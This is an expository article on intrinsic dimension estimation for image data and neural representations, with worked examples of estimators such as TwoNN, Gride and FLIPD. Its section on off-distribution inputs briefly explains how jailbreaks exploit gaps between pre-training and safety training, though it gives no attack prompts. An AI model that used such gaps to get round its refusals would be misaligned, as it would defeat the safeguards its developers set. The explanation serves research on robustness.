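# Intrinsic dimension estimates and what they predict about model behaviour off the training distribution

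## Intrinsic dimension and off-distribution inputs

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent variables needed to describe the set that data come from. It is often far smaller than the number of measurements in each data point. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high contains 3,072 numbers, but a collection of such images may differ in only a few ways. Researchers estimate intrinsic dimension for images, text and the activations inside neural networks, partly because it might help predict how a model will behave on inputs unlike its training data. Such inputs include images altered to fool a classifier and prompts that get a chatbot to answer requests it should refuse.

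### One object on a turntable

The Columbia Object Image Library (COIL-100), which Nene, Nayar and Murase described in a 1996 Columbia University technical report, contains photographs of 100 objects on a motorised turntable. A fixed camera photographed each object at every 5 degrees of rotation, giving 72 views per object. The photographs in TensorFlow's version measure 128 by 128 pixels. When shrunk to 32 by 32, each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue).

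That count is the ambient dimension D, the number of coordinates that record each data point. Each photograph is therefore a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Only the angle of the turntable changes between photographs of the same object. As the angle runs from 0 to 360 degrees, the point moves along a curve and returns to where it started. *Transport based embeddings with topological guarantees* (Carlsson and Carlsson, 2026) uses one of these objects as a test case because a full rotation should trace a topological circle, which is a single closed loop that may bend and stretch.

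The loop is the data manifold of this small collection. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025) explain in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators under the Manifold Hypothesis* that a manifold is a smooth object that looks flat close up, meaning that d coordinates are enough to describe a neighbourhood around each point. The number d is the intrinsic dimension, which is 1 for the loop. At the original 128 by 128 pixels, the ambient dimension would be 49,152, and d would still be 1.

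More freedom of movement means a higher d. *Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects* (2025) uses computer models instead of real objects and obtains a circle of images from one rotation and a torus, the surface of a doughnut, from two. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, work with small grey images of a square, an ellipse or a heart that vary in size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. For each shape, D is 4,096 and d is 4. But a plain round vase looks the same from every side, so its 72 photographs would be identical and d would be 0.

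Intrinsic dimension counts the variables needed to move a point along a manifold, however much the manifold bends. A curve has only one such variable, but it can bend through many linear dimensions. In a course exercise that Carlsson and Carlsson revisit, a linear projection first reduced the photographs to three coordinates. The projection mapped two similar-looking views to the same place, which turned the single loop into a shape with two loops.

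The remaining D − d directions lead off the manifold, and their number, the codimension, is 3,071 for the turntable. Suppose someone adds a little random noise, equally strong in every coordinate, to one photograph. On average, only 1/3,072 of the noise's squared length lies along the curve. The rest pushes the image off the manifold, to something the turntable and camera would never have produced.

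### Dimension at a single point

The definition that most estimators aim at concerns one point at a time. Take a point x in the data and let P(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn data point falls within distance r of it. On a curve, a small ball around x cuts out a stretch of length roughly 2r, so P(r) grows in proportion to r. On a surface the ball cuts out a disc, and P(r) grows like r². In general, for small r,

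P(r) ≈ c · rᵈ

where c depends on how densely the data lie around x. Take logarithms and divide by log r, and the result is d + log c / log r. The second term vanishes as r goes to zero. This gives the pointwise dimension, which Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, write as

d(x) = lim log P(r) / log r, as r → 0.

*On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (2025) defines the local intrinsic dimension d of a point as the dimension of the manifold the point belongs to, and relates it to the probability of a small ball around the point. In practice, this means counting neighbours within a given radius. Doubling the radius should double the number of neighbours when d is 1, quadruple it when d is 2, and multiply it by about a million when d is 20.

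The limit is an idealisation. Real photographs contain sensor noise, and at distances smaller than the noise the points spread out in all 3,072 dimensions. Digital images also store each pixel as a whole number, so at the smallest scale the points are isolated and the dimension is zero. The useful estimate comes from distances larger than the noise but still small compared with the overall spread of the data.

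### Why a data set has no dimension of its own

Strictly, the 72 photographs do not have dimension 1. A small enough ball around any member of a finite set, however large the set, contains only that member, so the limit as the ball shrinks is uninformative.

Dropping the limit and looking for the smallest number of variables that describes the data does not help either. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, point out that a one-dimensional curve can pass through every point of any finite data set. Take 10,000 images of television static, in which all 3,072 values vary independently. A sufficiently winding curve passes through all 10,000, so a single number, the position along the curve, identifies each image. This description is useless because images that resemble each other may be far apart on the curve. But the data set does not specify which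 points are truly neighbours, so the data alone cannot rule out the curve. Binnie and colleagues conclude that only the support of the underlying distribution, roughly the set of points it can produce, has an intrinsic dimension.

Inferring anything about that set from a sample requires a limit on how sharply it can bend. The usual limit is on the reach, the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a unique closest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, since its centre is equally close to every point on the circle. A curve that doubles back through 10,000 images of static would have a tiny reach. In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013) devised an algorithm that checks whether data fit a manifold below a given volume and above a given reach. A published intrinsic dimension for a data set is therefore an inference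 about the source of the data that depends on an assumption about how smooth that source is.

### The manifold hypothesis

In the turntable example, the free variable is known in advance. The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that high-dimensional data such as natural images, whose variables nobody controls, also tend to lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites an estimated intrinsic dimension between 25 and 40 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

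One argument for the hypothesis is that machine learning would otherwise be hard to explain. Koulakis and Seibold cite a theorem by Genovese and colleagues on how well any method can recover a manifold from n slightly noisy samples. Up to a logarithmic factor, the best achievable worst-case error shrinks as n^(−2/(2 + d)), regardless of the ambient dimension. Halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many samples when d is 1 and about 11,600 times as many when d is 25. If d were close to 3,072, no conceivable data set would be large enough to halve the error.

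The argument is indirect, and Schulte and Rügamer note that whether the hypothesis holds is still debated. It must fail when every coordinate varies independently, as in the static, because the data then fill the whole space. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* argues similarly that a single low-dimensional manifold describes photographs poorly, because neighbouring pixels depend strongly on each other but distant ones may be close to independent.

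Another objection is that a single manifold has the same dimension throughout, while handwritten 1s and handwritten 8s seem unlikely to vary in equally many ways. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, therefore propose that images lie on a union of separate manifolds, each with its own dimension, and that the classes in a data set approximately label these manifolds.

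Brown and colleagues tested the two parts of this claim separately. To test whether the pieces are disconnected, they used a type of image generator that turns random noise into images through a continuous function. Such a generator cannot produce a disconnected set, so if the data are disconnected, training one generator per class should beat training a single generator on all the data with the same computing budget. On a quality score where lower is better, the per-class generators scored 13.5 against the single generator's 19.1 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 133.3 against 146.7 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Splitting the images at random instead of by class gave worse scores than the single generator on both data sets, so extra parameters do not explain the gain. The evidence is weaker on two other data sets. On photographs of house numbers, the difference was within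 the error bars. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes with few images in each, the per-class generators did much worse than the single generator (209.9 against 145.0), although splitting the images by automatic clustering lowered the score to 134.3. To test the other part of the claim, they estimated the dimension of each class separately and found a wide range within every data set except the house numbers.

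The union version seems to describe these image collections better, but it is still a simplification. Brown and colleagues tested only images. They acknowledge that some classes, such as 1s and 7s, may belong to the same piece, and that dimension may vary within a piece.

Once dimension can vary, it matters whether a figure is local or global. The local intrinsic dimension describes the neighbourhood of one point. Schulte and Rügamer use the standard mathematical result that the global dimension of a union equals the largest dimension among its pieces. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) accordingly predicts that global estimates will usually exceed local ones, since describing a whole data set takes more variables than describing its parts, and treats the gap as useful information. Estimates do not always follow this rule. Brown and colleagues mixed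 two equally large sets of artificial dog images, with estimated dimensions of 22 and 3, and obtained an estimate of 5 for the mixture. Their formula in effect averages the reciprocals of the local values, which gives the simpler images most of the weight, and the result describes neither half of the data.

### Data, representations and accepted inputs

Dimension can be a property of a neural network's representations as well as of the data. An input's representation at a given layer is the vector of activations it produces there. The representations of a data set form a cloud of points whose ambient dimension is the number of activations in the vector. An image model computes one representation per layer for each image. A language model computes one per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word), and Schulte and Rügamer explain that researchers can use the last token's representation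 for the whole prompt because it encodes everything before it. It is less clear that representations lie near a manifold in language models, whose inputs are discrete.

There is also the set of all inputs that a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence, known as the class's perceptual manifold. It includes many images that no camera would produce, so it can have a far higher dimension than the photographs of that class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) considers what would follow if it had 3,060 dimensions in a space of 3,072: nearly every image would then lie close to it. A statement about intrinsic dimension means little until it specifies whether it concerns the data, their representations or the inputs that a network accepts. (Researchers also use the term "intrinsic dimension" for the number of parameters needed to train or fine-tune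 a model, which is a different quantity and describes no set of data.)

### Three ways to be off-distribution

An off-distribution input is one that the training distribution would rarely or never produce. Researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) consider several in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* and find problems with each. If every point off the data manifold counts as off-distribution, a photograph with slight camera noise probably counts too. If the test is low probability density, it may miss some inputs that the training distribution could never produce. It helps to distinguish three cases.

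**A rare point on the manifold.** A photograph of a dog in a wetsuit on a surfboard is unusual, but it is still a real photograph. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) places such inputs in the sparse regions of the data manifold. How much training can help with them depends on whether they were rare in the training data or absent from it. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves a guarantee that depends on the ratio of how common any sizeable group of test inputs was in training to how common it is in the test. If wetsuit photographs make up 10% of the test and the ratio is at least 0.01, they made up at least 0.1% of the training data. The guarantee does not hold when the ratio is zero, which the paper acknowledges is true of most cases of practical interest. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026)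 studies this harder setting, in which test inputs come only from regions where the training density is zero. Such inputs can still lie on the manifold. If a model trains only on images from the front half of the turntable's rotation, images from the back half are absent from its training data but lie on the same loop.

**A point off the manifold.** An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. For example, very small changes to many pixels of a dog photograph, in a pattern designed for the purpose, can make a classifier label it "cat". Researchers measure resistance to such changes by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried within a fixed perturbation size. Adding a better attack can lower this figure but not raise it. If a model labels 950 of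 1,000 images correctly, and still labels 600 of those correctly under every attack, its ordinary accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 60%.

The designed noise probably takes the photograph off the manifold. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) points out that a classifier's decision boundaries extend into the space around the manifold, where they may be much easier to cross than on the manifold. It also considers adversarial changes that stay on the manifold. "Adversarial" describes a change's purpose and its effect on a model, not where the changed input lies, so whether adversarial inputs to real classifiers tend to lie off the manifold is an empirical question.

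Pre-training can cover a kind of input that safety training does not. Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, then train it further to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. According to *Jailbroken* (2023), this can happen when the model learned in pre-training to handle some kind of input that safety training never covered. A harmful request in an uncommon format is an example. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) attributes the gap to the safety data, which are often much smaller and less diverse than the pre-training data, and assumes that a request with the same meaning in a common format probably does appear in the safety data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the gap by content, as unsafe material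 that pre-training included and the alignment data left out. This is only one of the taxonomy's four groups, so not every jailbreak is off-distribution in this sense.

Unlike the altered dog photograph, such a request may resemble ordinary pre-training data. If so, its distance from that data can't be used to flag it, and its position relative to the much smaller set of examples on which the model learned to refuse matters instead. A prompt is also a string of tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts as pixel values can. Work on jailbreaks that uses intrinsic dimension therefore has to measure it in the model's representations.

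## How intrinsic dimension is estimated

An estimate of intrinsic dimension starts from N points, each a list of D numbers. The points may be images or a network's representations of them. A perceptual manifold has no existing data set, so researchers must first generate inputs that the classifier accepts with high confidence. At small scales, a d-dimensional manifold is nearly flat, and most methods rely on one of two consequences: a point's neighbours spread out in only d directions, and the number of neighbours within a given radius grows like that radius to the power d.

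### Counting directions

Local principal component analysis (local PCA) estimates intrinsic dimension by counting the directions in which nearby data points vary substantially. For a point and its K nearest neighbours, the analyst computes the covariance matrix, a D by D table of how the coordinates vary together. Its D eigenvalues are the variances of the neighbourhood along D perpendicular directions. In a perfectly flat d-dimensional neighbourhood without noise, d eigenvalues are positive and the rest are zero. Curvature and noise make the rest slightly positive, so the analyst needs a rule for which eigenvalues count as large. The number of large eigenvalues is the local estimate, and the average of the local estimates over all neighbourhoods is a global estimate.

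Different rules can give different answers. Suppose D is 5 and the eigenvalues are 10, 8, 1, 0.4 and 0.1. A typical rule, which Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux credit to Fukunaga and Olsen, counts every eigenvalue above 5% of the largest, which gives 3. Binnie and colleagues list several others. Counting the eigenvalues above the mean, which is 3.9, gives 2. Cutting at the largest ratio between successive eigenvalues, here the drop from 8 to 1, also gives 2. Keeping enough directions to cover a fixed share of the total variance gives 2 if the share is 90% and 3 if it is 95%.

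Some rules compare the eigenvalues with a reference instead. In a permutation test, the analyst shuffles each coordinate separately among the neighbours, which keeps each coordinate's variance but breaks the relations between coordinates. The estimated dimension is the number of eigenvalues larger than those of the shuffled data. A criterion by Lim and colleagues uses the fact that points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 have a variance of 1/(d + 2) in each of its d directions. The ideal eigenvalues are therefore 1/4 twice and then zeros for a disc, and 1/5 three times and then zeros for a solid ball. After rescaling the neighbourhood to radius 1, the analyst picks the dimension whose ideal eigenvalues are closest to the observed ones in squared error.

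That criterion still assumes a flat neighbourhood. Gilbert and O'Neill's curvature-adjusted version, which Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux also describe, assumes the neighbourhood bends like a quadratic surface. Bending shifts some variance from the d main directions into the others, and a correction term adds it back before the comparison.

A point and its K neighbours span at most K directions, so the estimate cannot exceed K. A larger K raises this limit but makes the neighbourhood less flat.

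The participation ratio needs no threshold. Researchers usually compute it once for the whole data set, from the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_D of the full covariance matrix:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

If d eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly d. For the five eigenvalues above, it is 380.25/165.17, or about 2.3. A program can compute the ratio without finding the eigenvalues, because their sum equals the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries and the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squares of all its entries.

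The participation ratio can overestimate or underestimate d, however. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its points vary equally along two axes, so its participation ratio is 2. A closed curve that circles in ten perpendicular planes at once, at a different whole-number speed in each, also has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its participation ratio is 20. For 100 independent variables, one with variance 100 and the others with variance 1, the intrinsic dimension is 100, but the participation ratio is about 3.9 because the one large variance dominates the sum of squares. The participation ratio measures how many linear directions share the variance, which differs from the dimension of a manifold but is sometimes more useful.

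### Counting neighbours

The correlation dimension comes from the study of chaotic systems. Let C(r) be the share of all pairs of data points that lie within distance r of each other. On a d-dimensional manifold C(r) grows like rᵈ when r is small, so d is the slope of log C(r) against log r. Two radii r₁ and r₂ are enough for an estimate:

d ≈ [log C(r₂) − log C(r₁)] / [log r₂ − log r₁]

If the 72 turntable photographs are evenly spaced along their loop, 72 pairs lie within one step of each other and 144 lie within two. The count doubles as the radius roughly doubles, so the slope is close to 1. With real data, the slope depends on which two radii the analyst chooses.

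Dense regions contribute far more pairs than sparse ones, so the correlation dimension mostly describes the dense regions. Binnie and colleagues describe an alternative by Kégl for unevenly distributed data. It uses the largest number of points that are all at least r apart. This number falls like r^(−d) as r grows. Finding it exactly is intractable for large data sets, so programs use a greedy approximation.

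The same idea works around a single point. If the density is constant, the ball that contains K neighbours has twice the volume of the ball that contains K/2, so its radius is larger by a factor of 2^(1/d). The dimension d is then log 2 divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the larger radius to the smaller. For example, if a point's 10th neighbour is at distance 1.00 and its 20th at distance 1.07, the estimate is about 10. Farahmand and colleagues' manifold-adaptive estimator, one of the eight that Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compare, computes this estimate at every point and then averages the results or takes a majority vote.

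### Two nearest neighbours

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d’Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which estimates the intrinsic dimension d using only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ is always at least 1, and its distribution depends on d.

The derivation assumes that the data are equally dense throughout the ball of radius r₂ around the point. Only one neighbour lies inside that ball, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The ratio μ exceeds some number m exactly when this neighbour lies within the smaller ball of radius r₂/m. In d dimensions the smaller ball has a share m^(−d) of the larger one's volume, so that is the probability that μ exceeds m. The share of ratios below m is therefore

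F(m) = 1 − m^(−d)

Half of all ratios r₂/r₁ exceed 2 on a curve (d = 1), a quarter do on a surface (d = 2), and only about one in a million do when d is 20. The formula doesn't depend on density, because packing the points more tightly shrinks r₁ and r₂ by the same factor.

Facco and colleagues derive the same law differently, using a method that also extends to more distant neighbours. The ball out to the nearest neighbour has volume v₁ = ω·r₁ᵈ, where ω is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. The shell between the first and second neighbours has volume v₂ = ω·(r₂ᵈ − r₁ᵈ). If the points fall at random with constant density, v₁ and v₂ are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, so v₂/v₁ exceeds R with probability 1/(1 + R). Since v₂/v₁ = μᵈ − 1, setting R = mᵈ − 1 shows that μ exceeds m with probability m^(−d), as before. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in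 *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, shorten the proof by recognising the result as a Pareto distribution with shape parameter d.

Rearranging the law gives −log(1 − F(m)) = d · log m, a straight line through the origin with slope d. To estimate d, one computes every point's ratio, sorts the ratios, and assigns the i-th smallest the value F = i/N. One then plots −log(1 − F) against log μ and fits a line through the origin. Facco and colleagues leave out the largest 10% of the ratios because a few points with an unusually distant second neighbour can tilt the line.

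The law also gives a formula for estimating d without a plot. The probability that log μ exceeds s is e^(−ds), so log μ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the value of d that makes the observed ratios most probable, is N divided by the sum of the logarithms of the N ratios. On average this is too high by a factor of N/(N − 1), and replacing N with N − 1 in the numerator removes the bias.

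For example, five points might have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.35 and 1.60. Their natural logarithms are about 0.049, 0.095, 0.182, 0.300 and 0.470, which sum to 1.097 before rounding. The plain maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore 5/1.097, or 4.6, and the corrected one is 4/1.097, or 3.6. For the line fit, the values of F are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The fit leaves out the last point because log(1 − 1) is undefined, and the best line through the origin for the other four has a slope of 5.3. A one-point shortcut, which *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) includes, sets F to one half. This gives d = log 2/log μ, where μ is the median ratio. The median here is 1.20, so the shortcut gives 3.8.

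A spread from 3.6 to 5.3 is unsurprising with only five points. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* by Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022) includes a formula for confidence intervals, which gives a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 9.3 here. The standard error is roughly d/√N, so with 10,000 points it would be about 1% of d, provided that the density is constant at the scale of the second neighbour and the ratios are independent. Neither condition holds exactly. For instance, the ratios of points that share a neighbour are not independent.

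### More neighbours

Levina and Bickel had applied maximum likelihood to neighbour distances in 2004, using k neighbours per point instead of two. Given the distance rₖ to the k-th neighbour, the k − 1 nearer ones are spread evenly through a ball of that radius. By the argument above, log(rₖ/rⱼ) then has an average of 1/d over these nearer neighbours, where rⱼ is the distance to the j-th. The estimate at a point x is

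d(x) = (k − 1) / [log(rₖ/r₁) + log(rₖ/r₂) + … + log(rₖ/rₖ₋₁)]

Binnie and colleagues note that replacing k − 1 with k − 2 removes the bias in large samples and leaves a variance of d²/(k − 3). Suppose a point's first four neighbours lie at distances 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. The logarithms of the ratios of the fourth distance to each of the other three sum to 0.38, which gives an estimated dimension of 7.9 without the correction and 5.3 with it. Even with 20 neighbours, the standard error at a single point is about a quarter of d.

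To get a single estimate of d for the whole dataset, Levina and Bickel averaged the estimates over all points. MacKay and Ghahramani later pointed out that if we treat the points as independent, the most likely single value of d is the harmonic mean of these estimates, found by averaging their reciprocals and inverting the result. This is a clear improvement for small k when d is the same everywhere, but when d varies, low-dimensional points lower the average, as happened with the mixture of dog images.

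Other methods use more information from each neighbourhood. TLE also uses the distances among the neighbours, assuming that they all have roughly the same local dimension. DANCo adds the angles between the neighbours as seen from the central point, since random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. It then simulates a reference data set for every candidate dimension from 1 to D and picks the dimension whose distances and angles best match the real ones. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux call it arguably the most computationally intensive estimator. For 32 by 32 colour images, a full run would need 3,072 simulated data sets, though capping the range or interpolating between fewer simulations can reduce that number.

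A more basic problem with TwoNN is that it measures dimension at the scale of the distance to each point's second neighbour. In a large data set, that distance may be smaller than the noise, and TwoNN then measures the dimension of the noise. Facco and colleagues deal with this by keeping only some of the points, so that the second neighbour is farther away. They plot the estimate against the number of points kept and look for a plateau, a range over which the estimate stays the same. For 50,000 points on a flat plane with slight noise in 20 further directions, they found a plateau at 2 when they kept around 1,000 points.

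Thinning discards most of the data. Denti and colleagues' estimator, Gride, keeps every point and compares more distant neighbours instead. It uses the ratio of the distance to neighbour n₂ to the distance to a nearer neighbour, n₁. The argument for TwoNN also applies here. The ball that reaches neighbour n₂ contains n₂ − 1 nearer points, and each has probability m^(−d) of lying in the smaller ball whose radius is m times shorter. The ratio exceeds m when at least n₁ of these points lie in the smaller ball, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. With n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2, it reduces to the TwoNN law.

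For a general pair of neighbours, no simple formula gives the most likely d, but a one-dimensional numerical search finds it because the likelihood has a single peak. Denti and colleagues set n₂ to twice n₁ and increase both to see how the estimate changes with scale. On 5,000 noisy points along a spiral, whose true dimension is 1, TwoNN gave 2.99, and Gride with neighbours 750 and 1,500 gave 1.00. With more distant neighbours, however, the density has to be roughly constant, and the manifold roughly flat, over a much larger region.

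In *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) use a still newer estimator, L2N2, which averages −log(log μ) over the points. If log μ is exponential with mean 1/d, this average approaches log d plus a constant, which is 0.577 for the first two neighbours. Subtracting the constant and taking the exponential gives the estimate of d, which is 3.4 for the five ratios above. They prove that the average converges to this limit for any density on a smooth manifold, provided the density is bounded above and stays above some positive value. In small samples the relationship between the average and log d has a slightly different slope and constant, so they fit both once for each sample size, on simulated Gaussian data of known dimension, and reuse them for any data set.

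### Growth of a spanning tree

Some methods estimate the dimension from how a structure built on the whole data set grows as points are added. One example is the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the points using straight edges with the smallest possible total length. If n points fill a d-dimensional region of fixed size, the typical gap between neighbours shrinks like n^(−1/d). The tree has n − 1 edges of about this length, so its total length grows like n × n^(−1/d), or n^((d−1)/d).

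Quadrupling the number of points on a curve hardly changes the length of the tree, because the tree just runs along the curve. On a surface the length doubles. To estimate d, researchers draw subsamples of increasing size, build the tree for each, and fit a line to the logarithm of its length against the logarithm of the sample size. If m is the slope, then

d = 1/(1 − m)

In high dimensions, this formula is sensitive to small errors in the slope. The slope is 0.95 when d is 20 and 0.96 when d is 25, so an error of 0.01 changes the estimate by five. Binnie and colleagues point out that the estimate turns negative if noise pushes the slope above 1. Another version raises each edge length to a power α before adding them up, which gives d = α/(1 − m).

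Persistent homology, a technique from topology, gives the same dimension estimate. A ball grows around each of the n points at the same rate, and points join into one group once their balls touch, until only one group remains. The scales at which groups merge correspond to the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, so the sum of the groups' lifetimes grows with n at the same rate as the tree's total length. Persistent homology can also track loops and cavities, which yields other versions of the dimension.

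The spanning-tree estimate does not depend on the exact distribution of neighbour distances, which helps when the sample isn't random. In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) placed up to 200 points at even intervals along a helix. As they added points, the spanning-tree estimate approached the correct value of 1, but the TwoNN estimate grew without limit. TwoNN failed because each point's two nearest neighbours are the ones on either side, at nearly equal distances, so μ is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to zero. The evenly spaced turntable photographs will probably cause the same problem for TwoNN, but the spanning tree through them can't be longer than the loop, however many views there are.

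### Density under added noise

The remaining methods estimate the dimension at a single point using a generative model, a neural network trained to produce new examples like the data. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) describe several in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*.

Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of every data point, and consider the probability density ρ of the noisy data at an original point x. Up to a constant factor, ρ(x) is the probability that a data point lies within about σ of x, divided by the volume of a D-dimensional ball of that radius. The probability grows like σᵈ, as in the definition of pointwise dimension, and the volume grows like σᴰ. For small σ, therefore,

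log ρ(x) ≈ (d − D) · log σ + constant

For the turntable photographs, d − D is −3,071, so halving the noise multiplies the density at each photograph by about 2³⁰⁷¹. Noise in the 3,071 directions off the loop lowers the density by spreading probability away from the loop, whereas noise along the loop only moves probability from one part of it to another.

LIDL, which Tempczyk and colleagues proposed in 2022, measures this slope directly. It requires a separate normalizing flow for each of several noise levels. A normalizing flow is a generative model built from reversible steps, so it can compute the density at any input. The analyst evaluates log ρ(x) with each model, fits a line to the results against log σ, and adds D to the slope. Training a model for every noise level takes a lot of compute, and Kamkari and colleagues note that normalizing flows perform poorly on low-dimensional data.

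A single diffusion model learns the score at every noise level as it is trained to remove noise from images. The score is the gradient of log ρ, a vector of D numbers that points in the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises fastest. When there is little noise, the score at a point slightly off the manifold points back towards the manifold and is nearly perpendicular to it.

Stanczuk and colleagues turned this into an estimator, which Kamkari and colleagues call the normal-bundle method. It adds a little noise to x, evaluates the score at the noisy point, and repeats this K times with fresh noise. The K score vectors should span all the directions perpendicular to the manifold. The rank of the matrix with these vectors as columns is the number of independent directions, D − d, so subtracting it from D gives d.

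Finding the rank requires a singular value decomposition, which measures how strongly the vectors extend in each direction, and a threshold for which of the resulting values count as non-zero. Choosing this threshold is similar to the problem in local PCA. The number of vectors also has to exceed D, and Stanczuk and colleagues suggest 4D. For a 32 by 32 colour image, D is 3,072, so estimating the dimension at one image requires 12,288 evaluations of the network and then decomposing a 3,072 by 12,288 matrix.

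FLIPD, Kamkari and colleagues' own method, goes back to the slope used in LIDL but calculates it from the score at a single noise level. If the diffusion model adds noise without rescaling the data, the estimate is

d ≈ D + σ² · (tr ∇s + |s|²)

where s is the score at x, |s|² is its squared length, and tr ∇s adds up how fast each component of the score changes as the matching coordinate of x changes. The formula comes from the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how the density changes as noise accumulates.

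To see why the formula works, suppose the manifold is flat and the data are spread uniformly along it. At a displacement y off the manifold, the score is −y/σ², which is zero at x itself. Each of the D − d perpendicular directions contributes −1/σ² to the trace, so the bracket is −(D − d)/σ² and the formula returns exactly d.

Computing the trace exactly takes a number of operations proportional to D, but approximating it with random test vectors takes far fewer, which makes FLIPD fast enough for large models. Kamkari and colleagues ran it on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for pictures with about a million pixel values. Stable Diffusion first compresses each picture into a shorter code, and the estimates are for these codes, not the pixels.

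### Noise as diffusion

Tempczyk, Garncarek and colleagues (2025), in *A Wiener Process Perspective on Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Methods*, bring these methods into one framework. Adding Gaussian noise of variance t to a data set has the same effect as letting every data point wander at random, like a particle in a liquid, for a time t. Mathematicians call this random motion a Wiener process. The density of the wandering points obeys the diffusion equation

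∂ρ/∂t = ½ Δρ

where Δρ, the Laplacian, is the sum of the second derivatives of ρ in all D directions. Since σ = √t, the slope of log ρ against log σ is equal to t·Δρ/ρ. The left-hand side of that equality compares different noise levels, as LIDL does. The right-hand side needs only one, and writing it in terms of the score gives the FLIPD formula. With a perfect model of the density and very small differences in noise, LIDL and FLIPD would therefore give the same answer.

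The framework also yields an expression for the error. For a flat manifold, Tempczyk and colleagues separate the Laplacian into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, and obtain

slope = (d − D) + t · Δψ/ψ

Here ψ is the density along the manifold after the same amount of diffusion, and its Laplacian covers only the d directions along the manifold. The method needs the first term. The second is an error, which is zero where the data are uniform and tends to zero with t wherever the density is positive and reasonably smooth. But t can't be arbitrarily small in practice, because pixel values are discrete and a trained network only approximates the density.

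One of their cases shows how the estimate depends on the noise level σ even when the data don't change. Two long parallel lines lie a distance of 1 apart, with data spread evenly along both. When σ is much smaller than 1, noise almost never carries points from one line to the other, and the estimate is 1. When σ is much larger than 1, the lines blur into a single line, and the estimate is again 1. In between, noise carries some of the probability from each line to the other, and according to their formula the estimate peaks at about 1.56 when σ is roughly 0.63.

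In these calculations, data farther than about 4σ from x have almost no effect on the result, so Tempczyk and colleagues call LIDL, FLIPD and the normal-bundle method "isolated". They call two methods by Horvat and Pfister "holistic". These add noise in the same way but then examine how a generative model stretches space around x when it converts the data into a standard Gaussian distribution. Adding a distant cluster of data changes that conversion everywhere, including at x, so the result is harder to attribute to the neighbourhood of x. The error formulas cover only LIDL and FLIPD on flat manifolds.

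### The methods side by side

The usual division into local and global methods is loose. Averaging local estimates gives a global one, and Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux point out that any global method becomes local when applied to part of the data. TwoNN uses only tiny neighbourhoods but counts as global because it pools the ratios from all the points before estimating the dimension. The table lists each method in its standard form.

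| Method | Local or global | Free settings | Main cost | Quantity it targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local PCA | Local, then averaged | Neighbourhood size K; threshold rule | Neighbour search and one set of eigenvalues per point | Number of directions with substantial variance near a point |
| Participation ratio | Global | None | One covariance matrix | Number of linear directions that share the variance, which need not equal d |
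| Correlation dimension | Global | Two radii | Distances between all pairs of points | Growth of pair counts with radius, weighted towards dense regions |
| TwoNN | Global | Share of the largest ratios to leave out | Two nearest neighbours of every point | d at the scale of the second neighbour |
| Levina–Bickel | Local, then averaged | Number of neighbours k; type of average | k nearest neighbours of every point | d within the distance of the k-th neighbour |
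| Gride | Global | Neighbour numbers n₁ and n₂ | n₂ nearest neighbours of every point; a one-dimensional search | d at an adjustable scale |
| Spanning tree or persistent homology | Global | Subsample sizes; power α | One tree per subsample | d, from the growth of total length with sample size |
| LIDL | Local | Noise levels; type of model | One trained model per noise level | d at x, from the change in density with noise |
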